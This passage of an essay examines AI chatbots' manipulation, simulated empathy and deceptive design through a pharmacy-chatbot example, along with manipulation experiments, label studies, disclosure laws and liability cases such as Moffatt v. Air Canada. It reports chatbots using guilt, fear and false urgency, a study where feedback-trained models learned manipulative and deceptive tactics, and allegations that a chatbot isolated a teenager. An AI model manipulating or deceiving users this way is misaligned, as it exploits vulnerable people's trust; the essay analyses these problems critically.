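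Fogliato and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in 120 scenarios, with another language model playing the user for up to six turns. GPT-5.5 also judged its own conversations against ten criteria, and the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 judge them too. GPT-5.5 found that 82 per cent of the conversations followed the rules, compared with 80 per cent for Claude and 95 per cent for Grok. GPT-5.5 and Claude reached similar percentages but disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations, and both objected to only ten.

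The judge also affected which system came out best. GPT-5.5 ranked itself above Opus, 82 to 64 per cent, while Opus ranked itself above GPT-5.5, 97 to 80. Grok put Opus slightly ahead of itself, so the results don't prove that the judges favoured themselves. They do show that judges can disagree about what misleads people even when the definition leaves out intention. The judges still have to decide how much an omission matters and how firmly the system made its claim. If asked about "order today", they would have to decide whether it implied a deadline.

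### An experiment on manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) reports a large experiment by researchers at Google on manipulation by a language model. The paper defines manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening someone's capacity to reason, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model acts deliberately. It measures how often the model uses certain tactics and, separately, how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

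Nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each study concerned public policy, investment or health. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. In the first AI condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the second, it had a hidden goal, no instructions to use such tactics, and instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

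Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to have side effects. They could then give up part of a cash bonus for a trial supply. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or give money to an invented organisation.

The researchers had another language model look for eight of the tactics in the policy conversations. These included appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. "Your children need you, so order today" arguably combines guilt, fear and urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of responses when the model being studied was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't.

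The second figure bears on the trickery account because nobody had asked for those tactics. The researchers wanted the model to change people's minds, but they had told it not to deceive anyone. If the tactics were manipulative, nobody seems to have intended the manipulation. Pepp and her colleagues would still need to know why the model used them. It may have learned that appeals to guilt persuade people, or imitated political writing, which is full of appeals to guilt and fear. The study wasn't designed to find out why.

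Klenk also doubts that anyone can recognise manipulation from the words alone. "You promised to give it to me!" may be an attempt to make someone feel guilty, or a fair reminder. Likewise, telling the patient that untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke may frighten him, but it also gives him a reason to get treated. A count of the eight tactics is therefore at best a sign that something may be wrong.

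Using more manipulative tactics didn't reliably make the model more influential. In the policy studies, talking to the model strengthened or reversed people's opinions more often than reading the cards did, and made people more willing to sign a petition, but the instructions to manipulate made no significant difference. In the investment studies, the instructions made the model better at strengthening people's existing views but not at reversing them. In the health studies, the model without the instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's views, and the model with the instructions was the most likely to reverse people's views. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two.

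In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for multiple comparisons. The model may have tried guilt mostly on people who were already resisting, so these results don't show that the fourth reply would have put the patient off.

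The experiment also doesn't show how many people the model manipulated in Tarsney's sense. Someone who changed her mind may have heard a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call this part of their results "persuasive efficacy". To apply Tarsney's definition, they would have to compare each person's opinion before the conversation, her opinion afterwards, and the opinion she would endorse after seeing all the information and having time to think. They measured only the first two. The third would be hard to measure for invented supplements, because there is no independent research on them. It could be measured for a real blood pressure drug by giving some participants a week to read the relevant trials.

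### Letting people see the instructions

Tarsney proposes measuring AI systems this way but accepts that it would take thousands of hours for each model, and companies can cheaply produce many fine-tuned versions. He therefore suggests that other AI systems do most of the checking. These "defensive systems" would add missing information to AI-generated statements and track which models tend to mislead people. A browser plug-in might add to the patient's fourth reply that the price will be the same tomorrow and that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure.

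He also proposes three rules for what he calls extreme transparency. The first would require AI-generated content to identify the exact version of the model that produced it. The second would require it to include the prompt, so that people could see whether someone had told the model to mislead them. The third would require a record of the model's full, unedited output, so that a political campaign couldn't quote only the parts that suited it. A code on the page could give readers access to all this.

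Tarsney calls the approach minimal paternalism. The pharmacy could still publish "order today", but it couldn't stop the patient from seeing what the sentence left out. He thinks defensive systems would have an advantage over misleading ones, because it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it. Someone who misleads people also has to keep her story consistent.

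This may be too optimistic about the checkers. The judges in Fogliato and colleagues' audit disagreed about which conversations were misleading, even with detailed criteria. A defensive system made by the pharmacy's supplier might also overlook the tactics that the supplier's own model uses. Tarsney recognises part of the problem, since he thinks the law should require such systems only with strong assurances that their training is politically and ideologically neutral. It would help to show readers the verdicts of several systems from different companies, including where they disagree.

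The rules about prompts and versions would help the patient in different ways. If the managers had written "Mention the customer's family and get the order today", the prompt would show that they intended to pressure him. If they had only tuned the model on sales figures, the prompt might contain only "Be helpful", and he would learn more from test results for that version of the model. Neither would help him much if he had to scan a code and read several pages of instructions while worrying about his heart.

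## Is it wrong to make a machine sound as if it understands or cares?

Suppose the patient scans the code beneath the chatbot's third reply, "I understand how frightening this is", and finds that the pharmacy's instructions to the chatbot include "Use a warm, caring tone." Pharmacies tell their staff the same thing, so there is nothing sinister about the instruction. But if the sceptics are right, the chatbot can't feel for him as a pharmacist following the same instruction might.

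The same difference didn't matter much to the claim about strokes, because if the claim is true, he can use it whatever produced it. Sympathy doesn't seem to work like that. Suppose a woman's dog dies, and she gets a letter from her vet about how gentle the dog was on the examining table. She keeps the letter, but later learns that software writes these letters from the animals' records and that the vet never saw the one she received. The letter told her nothing false about the dog, but she had mistakenly thought that somebody spent ten minutes thinking about the two of them.

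### What an expression of feeling is worth

"I understand how frightening this is" suggests several kinds of empathy at once. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that psychologists distinguish between cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels), affective empathy (sharing the feeling), and motivational empathy (being concerned about someone and doing something to help).

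The patient could benefit from something like cognitive empathy even if the system felt nothing. Suppose he mentions that his father had a stroke at 60. A chatbot that connects this with his questions can tell him how much family history matters, which is probably what he wanted to know. That is a useful response to his fear, and he can judge it by reading it.

Shared feeling and concern are harder to replace. They are valuable partly as evidence, because a doctor who is worried about him will probably ring if his blood test looks bad. "I'm concerned about you" on a screen can be fairly good evidence of a call too, but only if the pharmacy has arranged for someone to make it. People also want to matter to somebody, whether or not any help comes of it. The woman with the letter didn't expect anything more from her vet, but she still lost something when she found out who wrote it.

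*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to the psychologist Anat Perry, argues that the recipient's view of empathy doesn't settle its value. A mother's empathy for her child has value even if the child thinks she is pretending, and therapy doesn't lose its value because some people dislike psychologists. The article uses this point against critics who dismiss AI empathy because recipients think less of it. But the same reasoning implies that a patient's confidence in a machine's empathy doesn't make that empathy real.

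### Deception by design

People have worried about this since the 1960s, when users of Weizenbaum's ELIZA attributed intelligence and empathy to it even though they knew it was a simple program. Their reaction made Weizenbaum one of the first prominent critics of AI. Mallory explains such users' behavior more charitably than Weizenbaum did, as a game of make-believe.

In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA, Judith Simon classifies deceptions involving generative AI according to what people get wrong. People may think they are talking to a human, such as a therapist, when they are talking to software. They may know that it is software but overestimate its capacities, for example by believing that it feels for them. They may believe misleading content made with it, such as a faked video or a scientific paper with invented references. Or they may mistake its function,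 as when they treat a chatbot as a search engine, even though it generates new text rather than retrieving existing text.

The patient clicked a button marked "Ask our AI assistant", so he knows he isn't talking to a person, but the third reply may lead him to overestimate what the assistant can do. Simon uses therapy to show why this matters. A client expects his therapist to have a certain attitude towards him, as well as to say certain things, and most kinds of therapy depend on that attitude and on their relationship. A chatbot may imitate what she would say fairly well without having the attitude. Simon accepts that a strict behaviourist, who thinks therapy works only by changing behaviour, might see no loss in this.

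No one has established that current systems have no empathy or consciousness and merely simulate them, though Simon thinks it obvious. A functionalist could hold that a chatbot partly understands what the patient is afraid of, which would make "I understand" partly true, though it still wouldn't show that anything in the system felt sorry for him. But the charge of deception doesn't depend on settling this question. The pharmacy has no good evidence that its chatbot feels sympathy, yet it lets the chatbot tell frightened people that it does, or something very close to it, thousands of times a day. A company that advertised a pill on so little evidence would be acting wrongly even if the pill turned out to work.

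Like Tarsney, Simon counts unintended deception as deception. She says intentions are hard to prove and the harm can be the same without them. She draws an analogy with discrimination law, which distinguishes disparate treatment, where an employer means to disadvantage a group, from disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages the group whatever the employer meant. A rejected applicant can rarely prove what an employer intended, so a rule about impact makes it easier to hold employers responsible. Simon wants to make it easier to hold AI developers responsible too, though she admits that her approach makes it harder to distinguish someone who has been deceived from someone who has just made a mistake.

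In American employment law, a test that screens out more women than men isn't automatically illegal, but the employer has to show that the job requires what it tests. By the same reasoning, if many customers come to believe that the chatbot cares about them, the pharmacy should have to explain why it needs the sentences that produce this belief. It would struggle to, because the chatbot can give the same information about blood pressure without those sentences.

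Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, thinks most discussions of deception focus on something that has gone wrong, such as a lie or a mistake. He coined the term "banal deception" for misleading features that are part of how a technology normally works, so that people hardly notice them. Alexa and Siri, for example, have names and human-sounding voices. Users don't mistake them for people, but the voices lead users to treat them a little like people. Film is an older example, since it shows still pictures fast enough that viewers see movement.

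Natale reports the computer scientist Toby Walsh's observation that ChatGPT owed some of its success to displaying its answers word by word, as though someone were uttering them. That display is fairly faithful to the process, because a language model does produce its text one token at a time. Typing dots that appear while nobody is typing are misleading. So even an accurate feature can make a machine seem human, which is a reason to ask what users come to believe as well as whether each feature is accurate.

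It's also doubtful that cinema deceives anyone in the relevant sense. The audience sees movement but doesn't believe that a train is coming into the room. Likewise, the patient may feel understood without believing that anything understands him. If that is all that happens, it is better called an illusion than a deception, and it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged him.

### Playing along

Natale himself says that people actively use their own capacity for illusion, as they do when they enjoy a film. He cites research in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, became strongly attached to it while knowing that it was software. So perhaps a person who finds comfort in a chatbot's "I understand" is like someone who cries over a novel, and the chatbot's maker is no more a liar than the novelist.

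This defence assumes that the user knows what he is dealing with, has chosen to play, and can stop. The patient meets only the first condition. He came to ask about pills and didn't choose to play a game in which somebody cares about him. A reader of fiction also knows where the fiction ends. If a character in a novel fears strokes, the reader needn't do anything about his own blood pressure. The pharmacy's chatbot, however, mixes its sympathy with real advice and a real order form.

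Knowing that something is software may not keep a person at a safe distance from it either. Natale argues that the line between belief and disbelief is less firm than people suppose. Followers of influencers know that the accounts are carefully staged but still feel close to the influencers, and users of digital platforms tend to overestimate how much control they have. Someone who talks to an AI companion every night for a year can correctly say that it isn't a person and still arrange his evenings around it, and unlike a novel, the companion has no last page.

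Children are the clearest exception. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, discuss *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT gradually became his main source of companionship, discouraged him from turning to other people for help and gave him information about methods of suicide. A lawsuit can't show how often such things happen, but if the allegations are true, the harm came partly from an agreeable, supportive style that most users would consider a good feature.

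Narwane and her colleagues describe banal deception as something users and systems produce together, because users fill in the gaps with their own social expectations. They hope that people who understand this can take back some control, but they acknowledge that calling users complicit may sound harsh. It would be worse if companies used the idea as an excuse. A man who leans on a rotten railing contributes to his fall, but the balcony's owner still ought to have fixed it, particularly if she knew that people lean there.

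### Comfort that is real

A defender of warm chatbots can drop the comparison with fiction and point to the results. If the patient feels calmer after reading "I understand how frightening this is", his calm is real, and he may think more clearly because of it. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe the general view that the important question is whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for. A machine also doesn't get tired of listening, and it is available at any hour.

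Part of the comfort may depend on people believing that the machine feels nothing. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 people about support after minor upsets, such as a rude remark. People who received support from an AI, or thought they had, worried less about being judged by their supporter than people who received it from a human, and they felt better as a result. Participants also expected little empathy from AI, so its replies tended to exceed their expectations, which made the support seem more effective.

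The finding about fear of judgement gives companies a reason to tell people that their chatbots are machines. A man who is embarrassed about his weight may prefer to discuss it with something that can't look down on him, and he gets this benefit only if he knows it's a machine. The finding about expectations is more favourable to warm language, though the effect may fade as people get used to warm machines. Raveendhran and Foulk collected people's reports straight after the conversation and caution that the results may not extend to serious distress or long-term support.

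The defence is weakest for long-term support, because it assumes that feeling better now is good for the user overall. A lonely widower may feel better every evening after an hour with a companion chatbot, and so stop going to the club where he might have made a friend. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) mentions that she and her colleagues had earlier found that users of companions on Character.AI tended to have lower well-being. This was a correlation, and unhappy people may be more likely to use companions. Asking users how they feel right after a chat can't show whether that explains the finding or whether the companions lower their well-being.

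Comfort can also serve someone else's purpose. The third reply helps the patient if it calms him enough to read the leaflet properly, but it harms him if it makes him trust the shop enough to order without mentioning his ibuprofen.

### Polite formulas

When a call-centre worker hears about a broken kettle and says "I'm sorry to hear that", we don't assume he is sad. The phrase acknowledges the complaint, much as "Dear Sir" opens a letter without expressing affection. If such phrases imply so little about feelings when people use them, they hardly imply more when a chatbot does.

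This is a good defence of "sorry to hear that", but it works only for phrases that hearers recognise as formulas, and the more specific a sentence is, the less it sounds like one. "I've been thinking about what you told me about your father" isn't a formula, and it is false if the software did nothing between the patient's visits. "I understand how frightening this is" falls in between. A customer who is annoyed about a late parcel will probably skip over it. A man who has just been reading about strokes at midnight may take it seriously, and a child may not have learned that adults say such things without meaning them.

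The pharmacy could test whether customers hear the phrase as an empty formula by replacing it with "Many people find this frightening", which is just as polite, also tells the patient that his reaction is normal, and is true. If the original is an empty formula, the pharmacy loses nothing by the change. If customers then trust the chatbot less or buy fewer pills, they took the original as more than a formula, and the defence fails for them.

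We often forgive false expressions of feeling when the person cares about us, but if a chatbot's sympathy is false, it lacks that excuse. Natale mentions white lies, such as praising a friend's disappointing dinner, which may do the friend good. The guest misstates her opinion of the food, but usually because she likes her host.

### What a label does to comfort

All these defences are stronger if the user knows he is talking to a machine, so telling him might remove the wrong. Psychologists have tested how people respond to the same message when they believe different things about its source.

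In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with. Each person then received a reply written by a human or an AI and labelled, sometimes falsely, as one or the other. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* points out that these two effects roughly cancelled out, so people who got an honestly labelled AI reply felt about as heard as those who got an honestly labelled human one.

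*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the label more thoroughly, in nine studies with 6,282 people. In the basic design, participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply that they thought came from either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote every reply. People who thought a person had written to them rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and it made them feel better. They rated it lower if they suspected that the person had used AI.

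Zhao reports an effect size of d = 0.34 for the first study, meaning that the two groups' average ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Her own replication, a student project with 272 people and a newer model, found d = 0.47, or about 63 per cent. So the label matters, but a message labelled as AI can still have value to people, since both groups in her study rated the replies highly.

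Rubin and colleagues also found that the label hardly affected ratings when the AI's replies focused on understanding the person's situation, but did affect them when the replies focused on sharing feelings or on caring, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. We would expect this if people can judge for themselves whether a reply shows understanding but want somebody to be behind the words when it expresses care. Many participants were willing to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI reply immediately. Some chose to wait just so that a person would read what they had written, even though they would get no answer.

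Wenger and colleagues let people choose between a human and an AI reply in each round, and always told them the truth about the source. In the first three studies, people chose a human reply 57 to 62 per cent of the time, but they rated the AI replies they chose more highly than the human replies they chose. The difference was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, though the human replies came from five undergraduate research assistants. The difference shrank to around 0.2 points in the third study, which used the best human replies from earlier research, including some from trained crisis responders.

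Participants in the first two studies also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had. They may only have meant that the replies looked careful, since the model had produced each one in seconds and, if the sceptics are right, wasn't trying to do anything. Everyone in these studies knew which replies came from a machine, so an honest label doesn't seem to stop people from describing a machine in terms that fit a person.

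These experiments show that people often care whether sympathy comes from a person, which makes it worse to hide the machine. Anyone who passes off a machine's sympathy as a person's gets a warmer response than the recipient would otherwise have given. The experiments can't show whether a machine's sympathy has the value that people attach to human sympathy.

### What a label does to persuasion

AI labels seem to have less effect on how persuasive arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model wrote the message, that a human policy expert did, or nothing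 about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, but that difference could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval: 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). Support rose by practically the same amount with the AI label as with no label. Nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so they hadn't just missed it.

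Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, the standard deviation of people's changes in opinion is about 16 points. A loss of 1.04 points is therefore around 0.06 of a standard deviation, and even the largest loss within the confidence interval would be about 0.18. Both are smaller than the effect of a label on empathy in the first study by Rubin and colleagues. The comparison is rough because that study measured ratings of a message rather than changes of opinion.

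Older participants were an exception, as the AI label reduced the effect on them by about three points compared with the human label. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm views, and used messages full of evidence and expert opinion. They think a label might matter more for messages that rely on personal stories or sound more human, which fits the results on empathy. Their study therefore doesn't show that "Your children need you" would have the same force with an AI label.

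Other studies did find that people rate text lower when it is labelled as AI-generated. In two experiments with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States, Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that this label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true and written by people. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar result in a setting close to the patient's. People rated medical advice as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when the label named an AI instead of a human author. They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI no higher than advice labelled as the AI's alone.

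These results are compatible if people can think less of a source and still be persuaded by it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a study in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. The survey also describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But rating an argument as unpersuasive is different from not being persuaded by it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in people's opinions directly.

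The conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories raise the same question, since people might have listened to the chatbot only because they thought a machine had no agenda. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found in an experiment with 955 people that the conversations still reduced belief when people took the AI for a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots change minds about health conspiracies despite seeming to be AI, not because of it. So the content appears to account for most of the effect, whether people think they are talking to a human or a machine.

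A notice that the patient is talking to an AI may therefore make the third reply a little less comforting, while the argument for starting the drug keeps most of its persuasive force. That is no loss if the argument is good, but the notice won't protect him from an argument that leaves out the ibuprofen.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have concentrated on keeping people from mistaking a machine for a person. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The button marked "Ask our AI assistant" probably satisfies it, but the article doesn't forbid the chatbot from then producing the sentence "I understand how frightening this is."

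California's law on companion chatbots, in force since 1 January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must clearly disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell him that he is talking to an AI, and during long sessions it must remind him at least every three hours and suggest a break. The law excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the pharmacy's chatbot, though a frightened man may confide in it as he would in a companion.

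China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to go beyond a notice at the start, by reminding users who showed signs of becoming dependent on the AI that they were dealing with one, and by suggesting a pause after two hours of continuous use.

Repeated reminders that a chatbot is software suit long attachments better than a single notice, which may mean little months later. But the Replika users in the research that Natale cites already knew they were talking to software, so a pop-up would have told them nothing new. It might still help by interrupting a long session.

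Some researchers have asked whether chatbots should be allowed to use the word "I", a debate that Natale also mentions. A ban would remove "I understand how frightening this is", but also "I found three trials", which misleads hardly anyone. It would still allow "You are never alone here." A narrower rule could prohibit companies from having chatbots claim feelings that the companies have no evidence for. The pharmacy could then keep the information about family history and the remark that many people find this frightening, and add the phone number of a pharmacist who can talk to him.

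## Who must answer for the influence if the system cannot?

The pharmacist's professional body can discipline her for giving the patient bad advice, but nobody can discipline the chatbot for giving the same advice. If the chatbot isn't an agent, it can't hold permissions, so any permission at issue belongs to the people who built the model, sold it or put it on the pharmacy's website.

The pharmacy's managers certainly chose a chatbot, wrote its instructions and decided how much to test it, and we can ask whether they were entitled to make each decision. But the patient's complaint is usually about a particular sentence, which perhaps no manager ever saw, so it is less obvious that the pharmacy said it.

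### Speaking through a machine

Butlin and Viebahn, who deny that current systems can assert anything themselves, also consider how people can use them to make proxy assertions, which are assertions that one party makes through another. For example, when a railway company's spokeswoman announces that trains will run on Friday, the company makes that assertion through her. If no trains run, passengers blame the company.

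In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes other philosophers who take this view of chatbots but disagree about who is speaking. Green and Michel think these systems produce speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Philip Nickel thinks responsibility for artificial speech lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all". The engineers seem the wrong choice for the pharmacy's chatbot, since they know nothing about the pharmacy or its prices. The deployer is a better candidate because it offers the chatbot's answers to its customers under its own name.

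But a company doesn't assert everything its spokeswoman says. If the railway company's spokeswoman tells reporters that the moon landings were faked, the company hasn't asserted that they were. For a company to assert something through her, it must have authorised her to speak for it on the subject, have some control over what she says (for example, by briefing her or correcting her afterwards), and be able to foresee roughly what she will say.

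The pharmacy's chatbot meets these conditions for many of its answers. The pharmacy invites customers to ask about medicines and orders through a button marked "Ask our AI assistant". The managers can change the instructions, block a topic or switch the chatbot off. They also know roughly what people will ask and how the chatbot tends to answer.

### An answer nobody foresaw

Suppose the chatbot tells the patient that he can return opened packs for a refund within 90 days. The pharmacy has no such policy, and nobody there wrote or expected the sentence. It still seems right to make the pharmacy honor the promise. A new sales assistant who invented the same policy would surprise her manager too, but he put her at the counter to answer such questions, and customers can't tell which of her answers she made up. Human spokespeople also choose their own words, so if a company were responsible only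 for sentences it foresaw, it would be responsible for little of what they say. The company only has to foresee the kind of answer, and everyone who sells through a chatbot should know by now that chatbots invent things.

But suppose the chatbot tells the patient that the last train home leaves at 10.40, when it leaves at 9.50. The pharmacy never offered to tell anyone about trains, so it hasn't asserted anything about them. It could have foreseen that a general-purpose language model would answer questions about trains, though, and it could have blocked them. The patient may therefore have a complaint about how the pharmacy set up its chatbot.

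Foresight also matters for the fourth reply, "Your children need you, so order today." *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that models trained to win approval from simulated users reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Simulated users may differ from real ones, but a pharmacy that tunes its chatbot on customer ratings now has a reason to look for such tactics, so it can't excuse itself by saying that nobody could have predicted the sentence about the children.

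### A complaint against the speaker

Löhr thinks the proxy view leaves out something no company can supply. Like Sparrow and Flenady, he starts from the responsibility gap. In a 2004 example by Andreas Matthias, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned. Some philosophers reply that this is just an accident and we needn't find anyone to blame.

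Löhr argues that we can't treat speech this way. To understand something as a promise or a statement, we normally have to think of somebody as committed by it to a particular person. If your neighbour promises to mow your lawn and doesn't, you can demand an explanation from him in a way that a passer-by can't. A drunk driver, by contrast, has to answer to the whole community. Löhr says chatbots create a "speech act responsibility gap". The hearer has a complaint against the speaker, and finding somebody else who is legally liable doesn't answer it.

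Löhr's main example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary household assistant that takes about a year to learn its owner's habits. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology, and Löhr accepts that the proxy view fits this case. But suppose the owner tells Alexa to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food, or Alexa promises to buy a new product when it comes out and then doesn't. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong with the device, can't explain why it failed, and tell him it is still learning. Löhr thinks the owner can't reasonably resent them or the company. If the device kept making such mistakes, it would be defective, and Amazon would have to answer for the defect, but not for each broken promise.

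Löhr concludes that either machines like Alexa don't speak at all, and we have no words for what Alexa did when it "promised", or they do speak, and we have to widen our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second option.

The example is not fully convincing because it depends heavily on what the owner agreed to. Someone who gets a cheap haircut from a trainee accepts that it may be uneven. Similarly, if the owner knowingly accepted a year of mistakes, he may have no complaint when one of them leaves his dinner cold. If he didn't accept them, he can complain to Amazon for selling him a device that makes promises it can't reliably keep.

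We can also describe what Alexa did without holding it responsible. People say "the satnav told me to turn left" without supposing that the satnav owes them anything. Mallory's make-believe and Williams and Bayne's proto-assertion are more careful descriptions of the same sort of thing. Widening responsibility to include Alexa might not help its owner. If Alexa has no money and no interests, it can't compensate him, and calling it responsible gives Amazon an excuse.

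Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, finds a similar dilemma in office email. An applicant receives a message offering her a job and can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. If an offer requires a speaker's intention, she may not have received one, and people can no longer rely on offers they get online. Cousens suggests that the message counts as an offer because of its effect on the "conversational score", a running record of what has happened in a conversation and what follows from it. This means giving up the traditional view that a speaker must have the right intention, which Cousens thinks is worth doing. The idea works best combined with the proxy view, because the applicant needs the offer to go on record as coming from the employer, who would pay her salary.

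### Duties that need no speaker

If a pharmacy shelf falls on the patient, he has a complaint even though a shelf can't assert anything. He might also have one if a chatbot gives him the wrong dose. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care not to harm those they could foreseeably affect, and product law makes companies answer for defective goods. Either could get him compensation without anyone having to decide whether the chatbot asserted something.

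Löhr thinks this kind of responsibility is too impersonal to replace what a speaker owes a hearer. But the pharmacy owes a duty of care to the people who might rely on its answers. The patient's neighbour, who merely hears about the wrong dose, can't sue over it. So the patient has a complaint of his own against the pharmacy. He doesn't get an explanation from whoever told him the wrong dose, but he can demand that the pharmacy give its evidence for the claim or, if it has none, correct it. Checking whether the claim is true doesn't require knowing why the model produced it.

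Negligence has a different weakness. If a human pharmacist carelessly misreads a label, her employer generally has to pay for the harm even if it trained her well, because the law holds employers liable for their employees' wrongs at work. A chatbot without a mind can't be careless, so a patient harmed by its answer would have to show that the company was careless. A company could then reduce its liability by replacing its staff with a well-tested machine that makes just as many mistakes. Even if there is no speaker, the law could prevent this by judging the chatbot's answer as if an employee had given it, or by making the company pay for certain false answers however careful it had been.

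### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt with a small claim over a chatbot's false answer. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept requests after travel.

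Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduced fare within a week. An employee had said on the phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. In February 2023, after months of emails, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link. The two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, paraphrased this as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. He held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from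 a static page or a chatbot.

To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that what it represented was untrue or misleading, that it had been negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this proved. He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another wasn't. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, but the decision gives $1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost ten dollars to a mistake in addition.)

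Rivers treated the false answer as Air Canada's own representation without asking whether anyone at the airline had meant it. That fits the proxy view, since an airline's chatbot is there to explain refunds. But the case didn't test an answer that nobody could have foreseen. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so an employee may have written the answer in advance. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Rivers also didn't say how much care would have been enough. An airline that had checked thousands of answers and corrected mistakes quickly might have had a better defence. The decision also carries less weight than a court's, as Business Law Today acknowledges.

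*Raine v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, raises a problem that Moffatt's claim didn't. Negligent misrepresentation requires an untrue or misleading statement, but a chatbot could draw a boy away from his family by constantly agreeing with him, without telling him anything false about the world. A complaint about that would have to concern the product's design and what the company did to protect him.

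### Effect without intention in European law

Besides the disclosure duties in Article 50, the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. This prohibition, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices under the AI Act* points out that the article bans placing such systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, and doesn't name providers or deployers. The prohibition therefore covers what people and companies do with a system, so nobody has to decide whether the system itself did something wrong.

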